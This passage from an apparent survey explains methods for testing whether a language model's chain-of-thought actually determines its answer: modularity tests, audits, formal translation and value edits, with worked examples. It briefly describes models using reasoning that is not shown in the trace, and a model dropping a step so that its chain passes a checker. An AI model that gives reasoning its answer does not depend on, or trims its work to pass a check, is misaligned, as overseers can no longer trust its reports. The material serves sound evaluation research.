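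### Whether a step uses only its stated inputs

A line such as "consistent_sports('soccer', 'NFL football and rugby')" suggests that the result depends on those two inputs. But the model can see the question and all the earlier text while it writes the result. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on its name and inputs. If step i has name Fᵢ, inputs Xᵢ and output Yᵢ, this means

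P(Yᵢ | Fᵢ, Xᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | all names and inputs up to step i, and all earlier outputs)

They test this by having the model perform the step without seeing the question or the rest of the trace. They put the output back into the original trace and have the model regenerate everything after it. Then they compare the new traces with the old ones on accuracy, number of steps and order of steps. If any of these differ, they run a control in which they cut the trace at the same point and regenerate the rest without changing the output, to check whether restarting the model partway through is enough to cause the difference.

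To see what the test could detect, the researchers broke a step by removing the first input from "consistent_sports". The step still had to compare two sports, but its listed inputs included only one. Accuracy did not fall (98.4%, compared with 97.4% before), presumably because the model read the missing sport from earlier in the trace. When the model had to perform the broken step without the earlier text, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but final accuracy was still 97.4%. The model often called the same function again, this time with access to the earlier text, and recovered the right answer. The average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65.

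An evaluator who looked only at final accuracy would have missed both the hidden dependence and the repair. The same could happen in an edit test that lets the model keep writing after the edited step.

Cohen and Cohen tested about 25 steps in the language tasks and found three that seemed non-modular, meaning that they depended on more than their stated inputs. The control left one of these unclear, and the other two came from a single task about errors in translation. Among the algorithmic steps, one was non-modular, another probably was, and three were unclear. No step in either group showed a significant change in accuracy. The test can provide evidence that a step is not modular, but a lack of such evidence doesn't prove that the step is modular. Even if all the steps were modular, the final answer might not depend on them.

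### Training models to write traces that can be audited

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write such traces without examples in the prompt. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on traces written by two Claude models. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and the right format. This reward does not require the answer to depend on the trace.

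The comparison model was another copy of Qwen, trained on ordinary chains of thought. The main test was a cleaned version of MedCalcBench, in which a model extracts values from a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. The structured model did better on calculations that use a formula (83.6% compared with 75.9%) and on those that apply a list of rules (43.2% compared with 38.4%). Across all ten benchmarks, the averages were close, at 59.9% and 59.1%. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the structured model scored 12.4%, while a model of similar size trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning scored 53.4%. The structured format works for routine calculations, but these results give less reason to expect it to match free reasoning on hard problems.

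An audit is a short test that a computer runs on the finished trace. Leng and colleagues load the trace into a table and check, for example, whether the number of rule-evaluation steps equals the number of rules the model listed at the start. If the model listed three rules and evaluated two, the trace fails the audit. The table below shows how accuracy differed between traces that failed an audit and those that passed.

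| Calculation | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Rule results summed correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formula | Arithmetic exactly correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

In the rule-based task, a failed audit is a useful warning, though more than half of the traces that pass still lead to a wrong answer. Almost half of the formula traces fail the arithmetic audit, with no loss of accuracy. This is partly because the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance while the audit requires exact equality, so ordinary rounding can count as a failure.

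Someone has to write a check for each task to use these audits. Leng and colleagues also tried typicality audits, which learn the usual order of steps by fitting a statistical model to the step names in a collection of traces. The audit flags sequences with low probability under the model as suspicious, and it doesn't require labels for which answers were correct. On the formula task, accuracy was 72% for the least typical third of traces and 97% for the most typical third, under one of the statistical models. The gap was also about 25 percentage points on the rule-based task.

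The method was less reliable on traces from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote them from examples in the prompt. With the same statistical model, accuracy on the rule-based task was 46% for the least typical third of traces and 32% for the most typical third, though the difference was not statistically significant. Typical traces can be wrong because a language model may make the same mistake often enough for it to become typical.

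Both types of audit examine the model's text without changing it, so a trace can pass every audit even if the model gets its answer another way. The audits mainly test validity and the completeness of a procedure. They can help an evaluator select well-formed traces but cannot replace the edit test.

### Choosing between the formats

| Format | Questions it covers | Precision of edits | Distance from ordinary reasoning |
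|---|---|---|---|
| Task generated from a program, graph or proof | Only what the evaluator can generate | Exact; the true structure is known | Large if the prompt prescribes a notation |
| Program or formulas run by an interpreter or solver | Questions that the model can translate into a formal language | Exact for the program, which may misstate the question | Large; the model leaves the calculation or deduction to a tool |
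| Trace in the form of a program's log | Broad, including steps that need general knowledge | Exact only where code can compute the later steps | Moderate; the model still does every step itself |

A generated task is the safest choice for a first experiment because the evaluator can rule out a bad translation if the model's answer differs from the implied one. A program written by the model is better suited to existing questions, as long as the evaluator checks the program against the question and then has the model answer without the interpreter.

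Log-like traces are the closest to ordinary reasoning, but their layout can make them look more executable than they are. If an evaluator changes Cazorla's sport from "soccer" to "rugby", a person can see that a touchdown is now plausible, but Python cannot infer this without a rule for comparing sports.

Other traces of this type contain steps that code can run. Leng and colleagues give the example of an auditorium with 500 seats, of which two-fifths are occupied and one-tenth are broken. The model's trace reduces the problem to 500 − 200 − 50 and gives 250 available seats. If an evaluator changes the 200 and every later copy of it to 250, they can compute that the edited trace implies an answer of 200. Cohen and Cohen found 16 steps in their tasks, including sorting words and swapping objects, that ordinary Python functions could check. As a practical compromise, an evaluator can let the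 model write the whole trace but edit only values from which code can compute everything that follows.

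## Translating free-text reasoning into programs and logic

Most chains of thought are ordinary prose, so an evaluator who wants to run one must first translate it into a formal language. Researchers call this autoformalization when a machine does the translation. The formal language may be first-order logic, which can express claims about all objects or some objects; SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers; or Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

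A bad translation can ruin an edit test without anyone noticing. Suppose a model writes that a $12 ticket costs $9 after a $3 discount, so four tickets cost $36. A translator turns this into a program but writes the discounted price as a constant:

```
ticket = 12
discounted = 9
total = 4 * discounted
```

The program correctly returns 36. If the evaluator changes the ticket price in the reasoning to $15, the total should become 4 × (15 − 3) = $48, but the program still returns 36. The evaluator would then fail a model that follows the edit and answers 48, and pass a model that ignores it and answers 36.

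Two recent methods translate whole chains of reasoning step by step. Their developers built them to find and correct mistakes, but an edit test on free text needs the same kind of translation.

### Typed steps

In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model first reads only the question and lists the starting facts, background assumptions and constraints. In a planning task, for example, a robot might start at (3, 4) facing east, with the constraint that it must never enter the cell (2, 3). Zhong and colleagues hide the chain of thought at this stage because a model that sees it may leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks, which would make the reasoning look valid.

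The translator then receives the question, this list and the chain. It splits the chain into small steps, and for each one it writes a claim, the earlier facts or steps that the claim relies on, and a type. Each type has its own check:

| Type | Example from a robot task | How the step is checked |
|---|---|---|
| ASSUME | Moving north increases the y-coordinate | A language model compares it with the context |
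| COMPUTE | position = [position[0] + 1, position[1]] | A computer evaluates the expression |
| DEDUCE | Turning left from east means facing north | A language model judges whether it follows from the premises |
| CONCLUDE | The complete route | A language model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

Suppose the robot moves one cell east from (3, 4) and the trace gives its new position as (5, 4). Evaluating the expression gives (4, 4), so the checker reports an error at that step. It also checks that no step relies on a later one, and after every step it tests any constraint that has a formula, such as position ≠ (2, 3).

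The language model handles the rest. Zhong and colleagues call its judgments audits, though they are much less predictable than the coded audits by Leng and colleagues. To keep each judgment narrow, a DEDUCE step has to name a rule, such as transitivity (if x = y and y = z, then x = z). A catch-all rule, "direct", covers deductions that fit no other rule. If any check fails, the original model is told which step failed and why, and it revises its reasoning, up to five times.

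The prompt already asks the model to number its steps and list the premises of each, so the method is not a pure test of translating free text. The table shows results with one open model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, in every role. CLUTRR is a set of stories from which a model must infer how two people are related.

| | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with an ordinary chain of thought | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
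| Correct when the model writes and answers its own checking questions | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Correct with typed steps and repair | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |
| Share of calculation checks that ran mechanically | 80.7% | 62–71% | 2.8% |

The gain is clearest in planning. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the improvement over an ordinary chain of thought is two more correct answers. On CLUTRR, where almost nothing can be checked mechanically, the typed steps do no better than the model's own checking questions. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with language-model audits, accuracy fell from 82% to 77% on the largest planning problems but rose from 98% to 99% on the smallest.

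These figures measure final answers after several chances to revise them, so they are only indirect evidence that the translations were accurate. In a separate test on solutions to GSM8K problems, the checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

### Formulas with a growing vocabulary

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each reasoning step into SMT-LIB and passes it to Z3, an SMT solver. In the paper's example, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The model's chain starts with the statement that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The next step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023."

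At this point, the translator has names for Charlie, Bob, birth years and living together, but none for ages. Its first attempt at the sentence fails, so it adds two declarations to the vocabulary and tries again:

```
(declare-const current_year Int)
(declare-fun age_in_year (Person Int) Int)

(= current_year 2023)
(<= (age_in_year charlie current_year) 18)
```

The translator gets up to three rounds of this before it marks a step as untranslatable. Its input includes the existing vocabulary each time, which makes it more likely to keep using the same name for the same thing.

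As a typed step in the style of VeryTrace, the same sentence could look like this:

```
{"inference_type": "compute",
 "claim": "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023",
 "compute_expr": "max_age = current_year - birth_year",
 "updates": {"max_age": 18}}
```

The typed step contains a calculation, so an evaluator can change the birth year to 2000 and rerun it to get 23. The SMT-LIB formula only sets a limit, so the evaluator has to use the solver to check whether a particular conclusion, such as Charlie qualifying for the benefit, still follows after an edit.

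The solver compares each new formula with the statements the method has already accepted. The formula passes if it follows from them and fails if it contradicts one of them. In many cases it does neither, and a language model then looks for a missing premise in the question, in a source document or in common sense. Here, the model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. If no added premise makes the formula follow, the method marks the step as ungrounded.

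Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that the solver would find a contradiction if the step had wrongly put Charlie's age at 15 or less. The premise and the birth year imply only that Charlie is at most 18, so he could still be 15 or younger. Someone born in 2005 turns 18 during 2023, so Charlie must also be at least 17. A human reader supplies this without thinking, but the solver would need it as a further premise to find the contradiction.

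Some steps have no equivalent in the supported part of SMT-LIB. In a problem about tax law, one step was "there might be jurisdictional implications", which states a possibility rather than a fact. After the model received the resulting error, it dropped the step, and the shorter chain passed. Dropping the step is reasonable if the aim is a chain that passes, but an evaluator who edits the shorter chain is no longer testing the model's original reasoning.

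With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, writing and translating the chains, the results before any revision were:

| Data set | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A chain that passes is more likely to have the right answer, but most chains don't pass. An evaluator who edited only passing chains would discard about 85% of the tax-law chains, and the rest might well be the simplest. The formal chains also contain a lot that the model never wrote. When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for missing premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter and 0.6% on tax law.

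As with LOGIC-LM, the solver's guarantee covers only the formulas, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may be wrong.

### How often the translation is right

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, had language models propose loop invariants for program verification. A loop invariant is a property that stays true each time a program repeats a loop. When a proposal failed, the model wrote a proof in prose, and a second model translated each step into a logical implication for a solver to check. In one case, a proof inferred j = m + 1 from j > m. The solver rejected this implication because j could also be m + 2, and the model used the feedback to add the missing upper limit on j.

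To check the translation, the researchers compared every translated step from ten runs with GPT-4.1 against the prose by hand. They judged 90 of 108 steps (83.3%) correct. Some errors occurred where a proof split into cases. The prose only divided the possibilities into x > 4 and x ≤ 4, but the translation repeated the goal of the whole proof inside each case. The translator also confused updates with equations. For example, x = x + 1 is a valid instruction in a program but is never true as an equation.

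An accuracy of 83.3% per step does not go far in a chain of several steps. If errors are independent, the chance that a chain of n steps has no translation error is

0.833ⁿ

At 83.3% accuracy per step, about a third of six-step chains (0.833⁶ ≈ 0.33) and about 16% of ten-step chains would be fully correct. To get 90% of six-step chains entirely right, a translator would need about 98.3% accuracy per step.

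Errors may cluster in difficult chains, in which case more chains would have no errors than if errors were independent. Accuracy in the ten runs ranged from 9 of 14 steps to 11 of 11. Two runs had no errors, compared with between one and two expected for chains of those lengths if errors were independent. This fits the formula, but ten runs are too few to test it properly.

An edit test sometimes needs only part of the chain translated. If an evaluator edits the fourth of six steps, and the last two depend on nothing else that needs translating, only three translations have to be right. If each has a 0.833 chance of being right, the chance that all three are is 0.833³, or about 58%.

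### Wrong steps that come out right

A translator also has to preserve mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) tested this with 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had judged error-free. GPT-5.2 wrote a subtly false version of each step, and a panel of three language models judged that 97.8% of the changes made the step wrong. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean.

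For each translation, an automated prover tried to prove the statement and also its negation. If it proves the negation of a correct step, the translator has introduced an error, which Cornish and colleagues call error induction. If it proves a false step, the translator has made the step true, which they call silent correction. They combine these rates into a single score:

lower bound = ½ × (share of correct steps disproved) + ½ × (share of false steps proved) + (share of all steps with no usable translation)

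A system with rates of 5%, 20% and 10%, for example, would translate at least 2.5 + 10 + 10 = 22.5% of steps unfaithfully. The true share could be higher because the prover may fail to reach a result and a translation can change a step's meaning without changing whether it is true. A system could get a perfect score of zero by translating every correct step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1.

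All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of the four at keeping correct steps correct, but it also repaired the most false steps on the three harder data sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that such repairs are a side effect of training systems to produce statements that Lean can prove. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors less often. Their prompt told them not to correct mistakes and included false statements as examples, which may account for part of the difference.

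The researchers also repeated the test of the specialised systems with false steps made by a simple script, mostly by changing a number or an operator. The prover then proved about 9 to 11 percentage points more of Goedel's translations on the harder sets. Crude errors may be easier for a translator to notice and fix, though the script also sometimes produced a statement that was still true. Edit tests often make this kind of change, so if an evaluator edits the prose and then translates it, the translator may undo the edit. It is safer to translate the original chain first and then make the same edit in both versions.

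### Typical errors

A dropped quantifier makes a general rule apply too narrowly. One ProofWriter problem has the rule that if something is big, then it visits the rabbit. Suppose the translator writes this only for the mouse:

```
Correct:   for every x: big(x) → visits(x, rabbit)
Mistaken:  big(mouse) → visits(mouse, rabbit)
```

Both versions give the same result if the question is about the mouse. But if an evaluator edits a step to make the tiger big, only the correct version implies that the tiger visits the rabbit. Cornish and colleagues found a related error in which the translator, Qwen Plus, changed the quantifier. The original step gave three equations for three particular numbers, and the researchers made one equation false. Qwen Plus wrote only that there are three numbers that satisfy the equations, which is true.

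The translator may also give one predicate two names. In the example about Charlie, it could write lives_with in the first step and resides_with in the rule about benefits. The solver treats these as unrelated, so it cannot conclude that Charlie qualifies, even though the prose is sound. An edit that moves Charlie out of Bob's home would also not affect the rule. The growing vocabulary in VERICOT makes this error less likely, but the translator can still introduce a new name instead of reusing an existing one.

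In other cases, the translator omits a condition. A step in one mathematics problem concerned the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1, for which abc = 1 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. The specialised system Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but left out that a, b and c are roots of the polynomial. The prover disproved the resulting statement with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

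The simplest silent repair came from StepFun, another specialised system, which was given the false step 2 × 54 = 118 and wrote a statement with the correct product, 108. Other repairs are harder to spot. One false step equated 1/(n² + 5n + 4) with 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)). Qwen Plus copied both fractions accurately but declared n to be a natural number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both sides became 0 and the false equation became true.

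A translator can also leak the answer by including in the premises what the reasoning is supposed to establish. One false step gave a customer's change as the amount paid plus the total cost, instead of minus the cost. Claude Opus 4.7 made this false equation both a hypothesis and the conclusion of the theorem, so the proof only had to repeat the hypothesis. The constant 9 in the ticket program is the same kind of error. The result no longer depends on the step that should produce it, so editing that step does not change the result.

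### Checking the translation

A first check is to run the translation before making any edits. If it doesn't reproduce the model's answer, either the translation is wrong or the answer doesn't follow from the model's steps. A translation that reproduces the answer may still be wrong, as the ticket program shows.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for solvers in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. Suppose the correct formula is "Charlie's age ≤ 18", but the translator writes "Charlie's age < 18". Both formulas have solutions, so the solver returns "satisfiable" for both. Any score based only on this verdict is the same for both, so it can't be used to identify the correct translation. On pairs like this, such a score has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen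 wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Equivalence testing does distinguish the two formulas if the evaluator has a reference translation known to be right. The solver looks for a case that satisfies the candidate but not the reference, then for one that satisfies the reference but not the candidate. The formulas are equivalent only if neither exists. Here, the first search finds nothing because anyone under 18 is also at most 18, so testing only in that direction would miss the difference. The second search finds a case where Charlie is exactly 18.

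The main difficulty is getting a reference translation. Generated tasks come with one, but for a model's own prose someone usually has to write it by hand, and it may contain errors too. The candidate and the reference also need matching vocabularies. A candidate that uses resides_with throughout could be a good translation, but the solver cannot match it to a reference that uses lives_with until someone aligns the names.

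Back-translation needs no reference. A language model turns the formula back into prose, and the evaluator compares the result with the original text. In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.578 on 488 translations, barely better than chance, possibly because small logical differences become small differences in wording, such as "under 18" and "at most 18", which are easy to overlook.

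Translating the same text five times and measuring the agreement worked better, with an AUROC of 0.863 on a larger set of 950 translations. But this method can't detect a mistake that the translator makes every time. The researchers also trained a language model to judge translations, using labels from equivalence tests, and it reached 0.961 on the larger set. About a third of these test items had a source text that also appeared in training, but the score was still 0.955 without them. The set consists of translated problems, so the judge may perform differently on steps from a chain of thought.

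Blind context extraction, which lists the constraints before seeing the reasoning, mainly protects against leaving constraints out. When Zhong and colleagues merged the extraction and translation stages, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 88.4% on small planning problems and from 90.0% to 86.7% on AIME, a difference of one problem. On 150 CLUTRR questions, it rose slightly, from 69.3% to 70.7%. Even with separate stages, a false assumption can enter the context and support a wrong step, because the translator is prompted to add any assumptions that appear only in the reasoning.

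People can check the meaning directly, but only for a sample. Li and colleagues inspected 108 steps, which still leaves considerable uncertainty. If the steps are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the translator's accuracy is about 75% to 89%, so between 18% and 50% of six-step chains could be translated without errors.

Inspecting a random sample of chains, including apparent successes, avoids biasing the model's score upward. If an evaluator inspects only the suspicious-looking chains, where the model's answer differs from the implied answer, corrections can raise the score but never lower it. The evaluator would miss errors like the one in the ticket program, which make a model that ignores the edit appear to comply.

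## Making an edit and computing the answer it implies

A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 30 of the pens singly. It packs the rest into sets of 6, discards any leftover pens and sells each set for $4. When a user asks how much the sets bring in, a model writes this trace and answers $44:

```
Pens bought: 12 * 8 = 96
Pens left: 96 - 30 = 66
Sets: 66 / 6 = 11
Total: 11 * 4 = 44
```

To test whether the answer depends on the 66, an evaluator can change it to 72. The remaining pens then make 12 sets, so the total should be $48. The full procedure has six steps:

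1. Build the dependency graph, which records the numbers and earlier results that each line uses. Here, the number of sets depends on the pens left, and the total depends on the number of sets.
2. Choose a load-bearing value, meaning one on which the final answer depends according to the graph. The 66 qualifies.
3. Override it by setting it to 72 and ignoring the subtraction that used to produce it.
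4. Replay its descendants, which are all the values that depend on it directly or indirectly. The number of sets becomes 12 and the total becomes 48. The 96 stays as it was because it doesn't depend on the pens left.
5. Record the implied answer, $48, and check that it differs from the original $44.
6. Render the edit in the trace's own format, for example as "Pens left: 72", and have the model finish from there.

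A short Python program can do the calculation:

```
steps = {
    "pens":  lambda v: 12 * 8,
    "left":  lambda v: v["pens"] - 30,
    "sets":  lambda v: v["left"] // 6,
    "total": lambda v: v["sets"] * 4,
}

def replay(edit):
    v = {}
    for name, rule in steps.items():
        v[name] = edit[name] if name in edit else rule(v)
    return v["total"]

replay({})             # 44
replay({"left": 72})   # 48
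```

The program goes through the lines in order and calculates each value unless the evaluator has set it. The // operator divides and rounds down, which discards the leftover pens.

### From equations to a graph

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives a simple rule for building the graph when the trace consists of equations. The method looks for each number in a calculation first in the question and then, if it isn't there, among the results of earlier steps. It treats a number found in neither place as a constant. In "96 - 30", the 96 matches the result of the first line and the 30 matches a number in the question.

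If the sets cost $6 each, a rule that matches numbers by value could not distinguish the price from the number of pens in a set, and an edit to one might change the other. The rule also has to run on the original trace, because after the edit there are 12 sets, and a program that rebuilt the graph from the new text would match that 12 to the 12 boxes. Hegde notes that the parser also cannot distinguish an equation the model keeps from one it later corrects, as in "12 × 4 = 46 ... no, 48".

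### The edit as an intervention

Each line of the trace can also serve as a structural equation, which determines a value from its direct causes. Let B be the number of boxes, N the number of pens in a box, P the pens bought, L the pens left, S the number of sets and T the total in dollars. Then

P = B × N
L = P − 30
S = ⌊L / 6⌋
T = 4 × S

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The general form is

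Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Vᵢ is a value, PAᵢ are its parents (the values it uses directly), fᵢ is the rule that combines them, and Uᵢ stands for any influence that the trace does not show. The pens problem has no hidden influences, so U drops out.

The operation do(L = 72) deletes the equation for L, puts 72 in its place and keeps all the other equations. The implied answer is therefore

T under do(L = 72) = 4 × ⌊72 / 6⌋ = 48

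Setting a value differs from seeing it. Someone who saw "72 pens left" in a response might infer that the shop had sold only 24 pens. After do(L = 72), the shop has still bought 96 pens and sold 30, and only the values computed from L change.

Somov and colleagues apply the do-operator to the whole trace, but the same notation works for a single step of prose. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, uses do(sₖ = s′ₖ) to denote replacing step sₖ with a contradictory thought s′ₖ. Prose has no equations to recompute, so the evaluator has to run the agent again from the edited step.

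### Edits that cannot test anything

If the evaluator changes 66 to 67, the shop packs 11 sets, discards one pen and still makes $44, so a model should give the same answer whether it follows the edit or ignores it. The same is true of every value up to 71, even though the answer is computed from this line. The evaluator therefore has to check that the particular edit changes the answer, as well as checking the graph.

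Hegde sets five conditions for editing a number in a question:

- The reasoning uses the number. Suppose the trace also noted that 96 pens make 8 dozen. Nothing depends on this remark, so changing it would not affect the total.
- The number occurs only once in the question, so it is clear which one to change.
- The new number does not match another number in the question.
- Whole numbers stay whole and positive numbers stay positive.
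- The edit changes the implied answer.

These conditions rule out many questions. Of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, 937 (71.0%) allowed at least one suitable edit.

The conditions are also useful, with small changes, for editing a trace. Changing 66 to 96 would imply 16 sets and $64, but a model could also reach $64 by skipping the subtraction and dividing the 96 pens from the first line. Even the edit to 72 has a slight weakness, since a model could also get $48 by mistakenly multiplying the 12 boxes by $4. Changing 66 to 78 avoids this problem because it implies 13 sets and $52, and 13 appears nowhere else.

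An executor can check that an edit runs, but not that it makes sense. If the evaluator changes 12 * 8 to 12 + 8, the shop has 20 pens, sells 30 and is left with minus 10. Python divides these into sets, rounds down to minus 2 and returns a total of minus $8 without an error. A model that gives a different answer may have followed the edit until it reached the impossible number of pens.

### Values, operators, premises and inputs

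The evaluator can change different parts of the problem:

| Type of edit | Example | Replayed steps | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 66 pens left becomes 72 | 12 sets | $48 |
| Operator | 96 − 30 becomes 96 + 30 | 126 pens left, 21 sets | $84 |
| Premise | Each set holds 3 pens instead of 6 | 22 sets | $88 |
| Input | The question has 18 boxes instead of 12 | 144 pens bought, 114 left, 19 sets | $76 |

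A value edit is the most precise because it changes one result and leaves every rule in place. It requires the rules to give an answer for the new value, which is rarely a problem in arithmetic but can be when the steps look things up. In the tasks from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), a model follows a chain of two to six facts about things with invented names. If the evaluator replaces one name in the chain, the prompt must contain a fact that leads on from the new name. The original prompt includes these extra facts, so the evaluator can make the edit without changing the question.

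An operator edit is meant to test whether the model carries out the operation in the text. An evaluator who changes the minus sign in "96 - 30 = 66" to a plus also has to change the result to 126, or the line will contradict itself. The model can then continue from 126 without looking at the operator. Operator edits work better when the trace leaves out intermediate results. Somov and colleagues edit operators in queries that check a claim against a table. If a query looks for rows with a value greater than some number, the evaluator can change "greater" to "less", and the model has to work out the new result itself.

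A premise edit changes an assumption in the reasoning, such as the size of a set or a rule in a logic problem. Several steps may depend on one premise, so the evaluator has to replay all of them. If the premise also appears in the question, as the size of the set does here, changing it only in the trace makes the trace contradict the question.

An input edit changes the question. The original trace no longer fits, so the model normally writes a new one. This avoids the contradiction, but it tests whether the model follows the same procedure on a new problem rather than whether it uses a particular value written in the trace.

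The best type of edit also depends on the task. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) override intermediate values in arithmetic problems and logic circuits. For tasks in which the model decides whether one point in a network can be reached from another, they instead change one of the connections in the input and recompute the answer.

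### Placebo edits

A placebo edit changes the wording or form of a step but leaves the implied answer the same. For example, the evaluator could rewrite "Pens left: 66" as "Remaining pens: 66". If the model then answers $40 instead of $44, its answer depends on something other than the content of the step, which may be the wording or the interruption itself.

Pan and Pan score a placebo edit by checking whether the model gives the correct answer to the original task. For an edit test, comparing the answer with the model's answer before the edit is more useful. If the model wrongly answers $40 both times, it has made a mistake, but the rewording did not affect its answer.

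Placebo edits are particularly important if the evaluator counts every changed answer as evidence that the model uses its steps. They matter less for compliance, because a model that the edit merely disturbs is unlikely to answer exactly $48. They still help explain failures, because if a model often changes its answer after a placebo edit, some of its wrong answers after real edits probably have the same cause.

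The change from 66 to 67 can serve as a further control. Like the change to 72, it contradicts the previous line, but it still implies an answer of $44. If the model gives another answer, the contradiction itself may be the cause.

### How much of the trace to show

The executor always replays the later steps to find the implied answer. The evaluator must decide separately which of them to show the model. After changing 66 to 72, there are four main options:

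| Text after "Pens left: 72" | What an answer of $48 could mean |
|---|---|
| The old lines, with 11 sets and $44 | The model recalculated from 72 despite the old values |
| Nothing | The model continued from 72 |
| The replayed number of sets, 12 | The model used 72, or only multiplied the 12 by $4 |
| All the replayed lines, including the total of $48 | The model may have copied the last line |

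If the old lines remain, the model can copy the old values, as it can with edits to prose. But a model shown the replayed total could ignore all the reasoning, copy $48 and pass. Somov and colleagues avoid this by leaving the final answer blank, as in the f(3) example.

Replaying the number of sets helps test whether the model uses the trace as a whole, and it leaves the model less arithmetic to do. But it makes the test less specific, because the model can then reach $48 without using the 72. To test the edited line itself, the evaluator should leave out everything that follows from it.

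In their text test, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replace the name in one step, delete the rest and let the model continue. The small open model Qwen3-4B gave the implied answer after 88.2% of 873 such edits. If the model continues in writing, the evaluator can also see where it departs from the edit. For example, a model that writes "72 / 6 = 12" has used the new value, and one that writes "Actually, 96 - 30 = 66" has rejected it.

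The model can recover the 66 from the 96 pens bought and the 30 sold, even with the later lines deleted. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers intervened on individual reasoning steps in four ways, including removing, replacing and paraphrasing them, and the outcomes were highly correlated. They attribute this to redundancy, because a model can often recover the right answer from other steps when an important one has changed.

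The evaluator also has to decide how to write the edited line. "Pens left: 96 - 30 = 72" contains a false equation, which the model may correct. "Pens left: 72" is less obviously wrong, but it still conflicts with the question. Pan and Pan mark the new value as fixed in the task itself, as in "S3 = 12 (given)", and have the model solve the edited task from the beginning. This removes the contradiction, but getting the implied answer then shows only that the model can calculate from a value it was told to use, not that its original answer depended on its own trace.

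Finally, the evaluator should run the finished text through the executor again. In the pens trace, the 66 appears a second time in the line about sets and is easy to leave unchanged there. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had a program recompute the original and edited answers from the text of their prompts, and all 1,000 cases passed. The evaluator can also check the scoring with a solver that is certain to follow the edits. Pan and Pan ran such a solver on 50 tasks and got a compliance rate of 100%, so the scoring had not wrongly failed any of its answers.

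### When the problem contains a hidden value

All the edits so far are plain interventions, in which the evaluator sets a value and calculates what follows. A full counterfactual describes how a particular case would have turned out if one thing had been different and everything else about that case, including facts that nobody recorded, had stayed the same.

Suppose the shop also threw out some damaged pens before packing the sets. The question does not give their number, but it does say that the sets brought in $40. How much would they have brought in if the shop had bought 13 boxes instead of 12? The answer takes three stages:

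1. Abduction means inferring the hidden value from what happened. A total of $40 means 10 sets, so the shop had between 60 and 65 pens left. Without damage it would have had 66, so between 1 and 6 pens were damaged.
2. Intervention means making the change. The shop now buys 13 boxes, or 104 pens.
3. Prediction means calculating the result with the same hidden value. After selling 30 pens and throwing out between 1 and 6, the shop has between 68 and 73 left. It makes $48 if one or two pens were damaged and $44 if there were more.

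Both answers are possible because the observed total does not determine the number of damaged pens. If the question stated that three pens were damaged, the first stage would be unnecessary and the answer would be $44.

Most edit tests do not need abduction because the trace and the question contain every relevant value. An exception is a program that draws a random number. If the replay draws a new number, the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edit, so the evaluator should record the original number and reuse it.

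Papers on language models often use "counterfactual" for plain interventions. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that this makes models look better at counterfactual reasoning than they are. They generated Python functions with a hidden input, so that a model would need all three stages. A slightly shortened example is:

```
def g(x, r):        # r is a hidden whole number from 2 to 8
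    if x > 15:
        if r < 5:
            return x + r
        return r * x
    return r - x
```

Suppose g returned 19 when x was 16. The hidden r must have been 3, since multiplying 16 by 5 or more would give at least 80. If x had been 10, the function would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. In some functions, as in the problem with the damaged pens, several hidden values fit the observation, and the model has to list every possible result. For comparison, Vashishtha and colleagues made a version of each question that reveals r.

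They also trained small Qwen models on functions with simple if–else branches. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded exactly correct answers. The table shows the share of counterfactual questions for which each model gave exactly the right set of answers.

| Model | Simple if–else branches | Three hidden values | While loops |
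|---|---|---|---|
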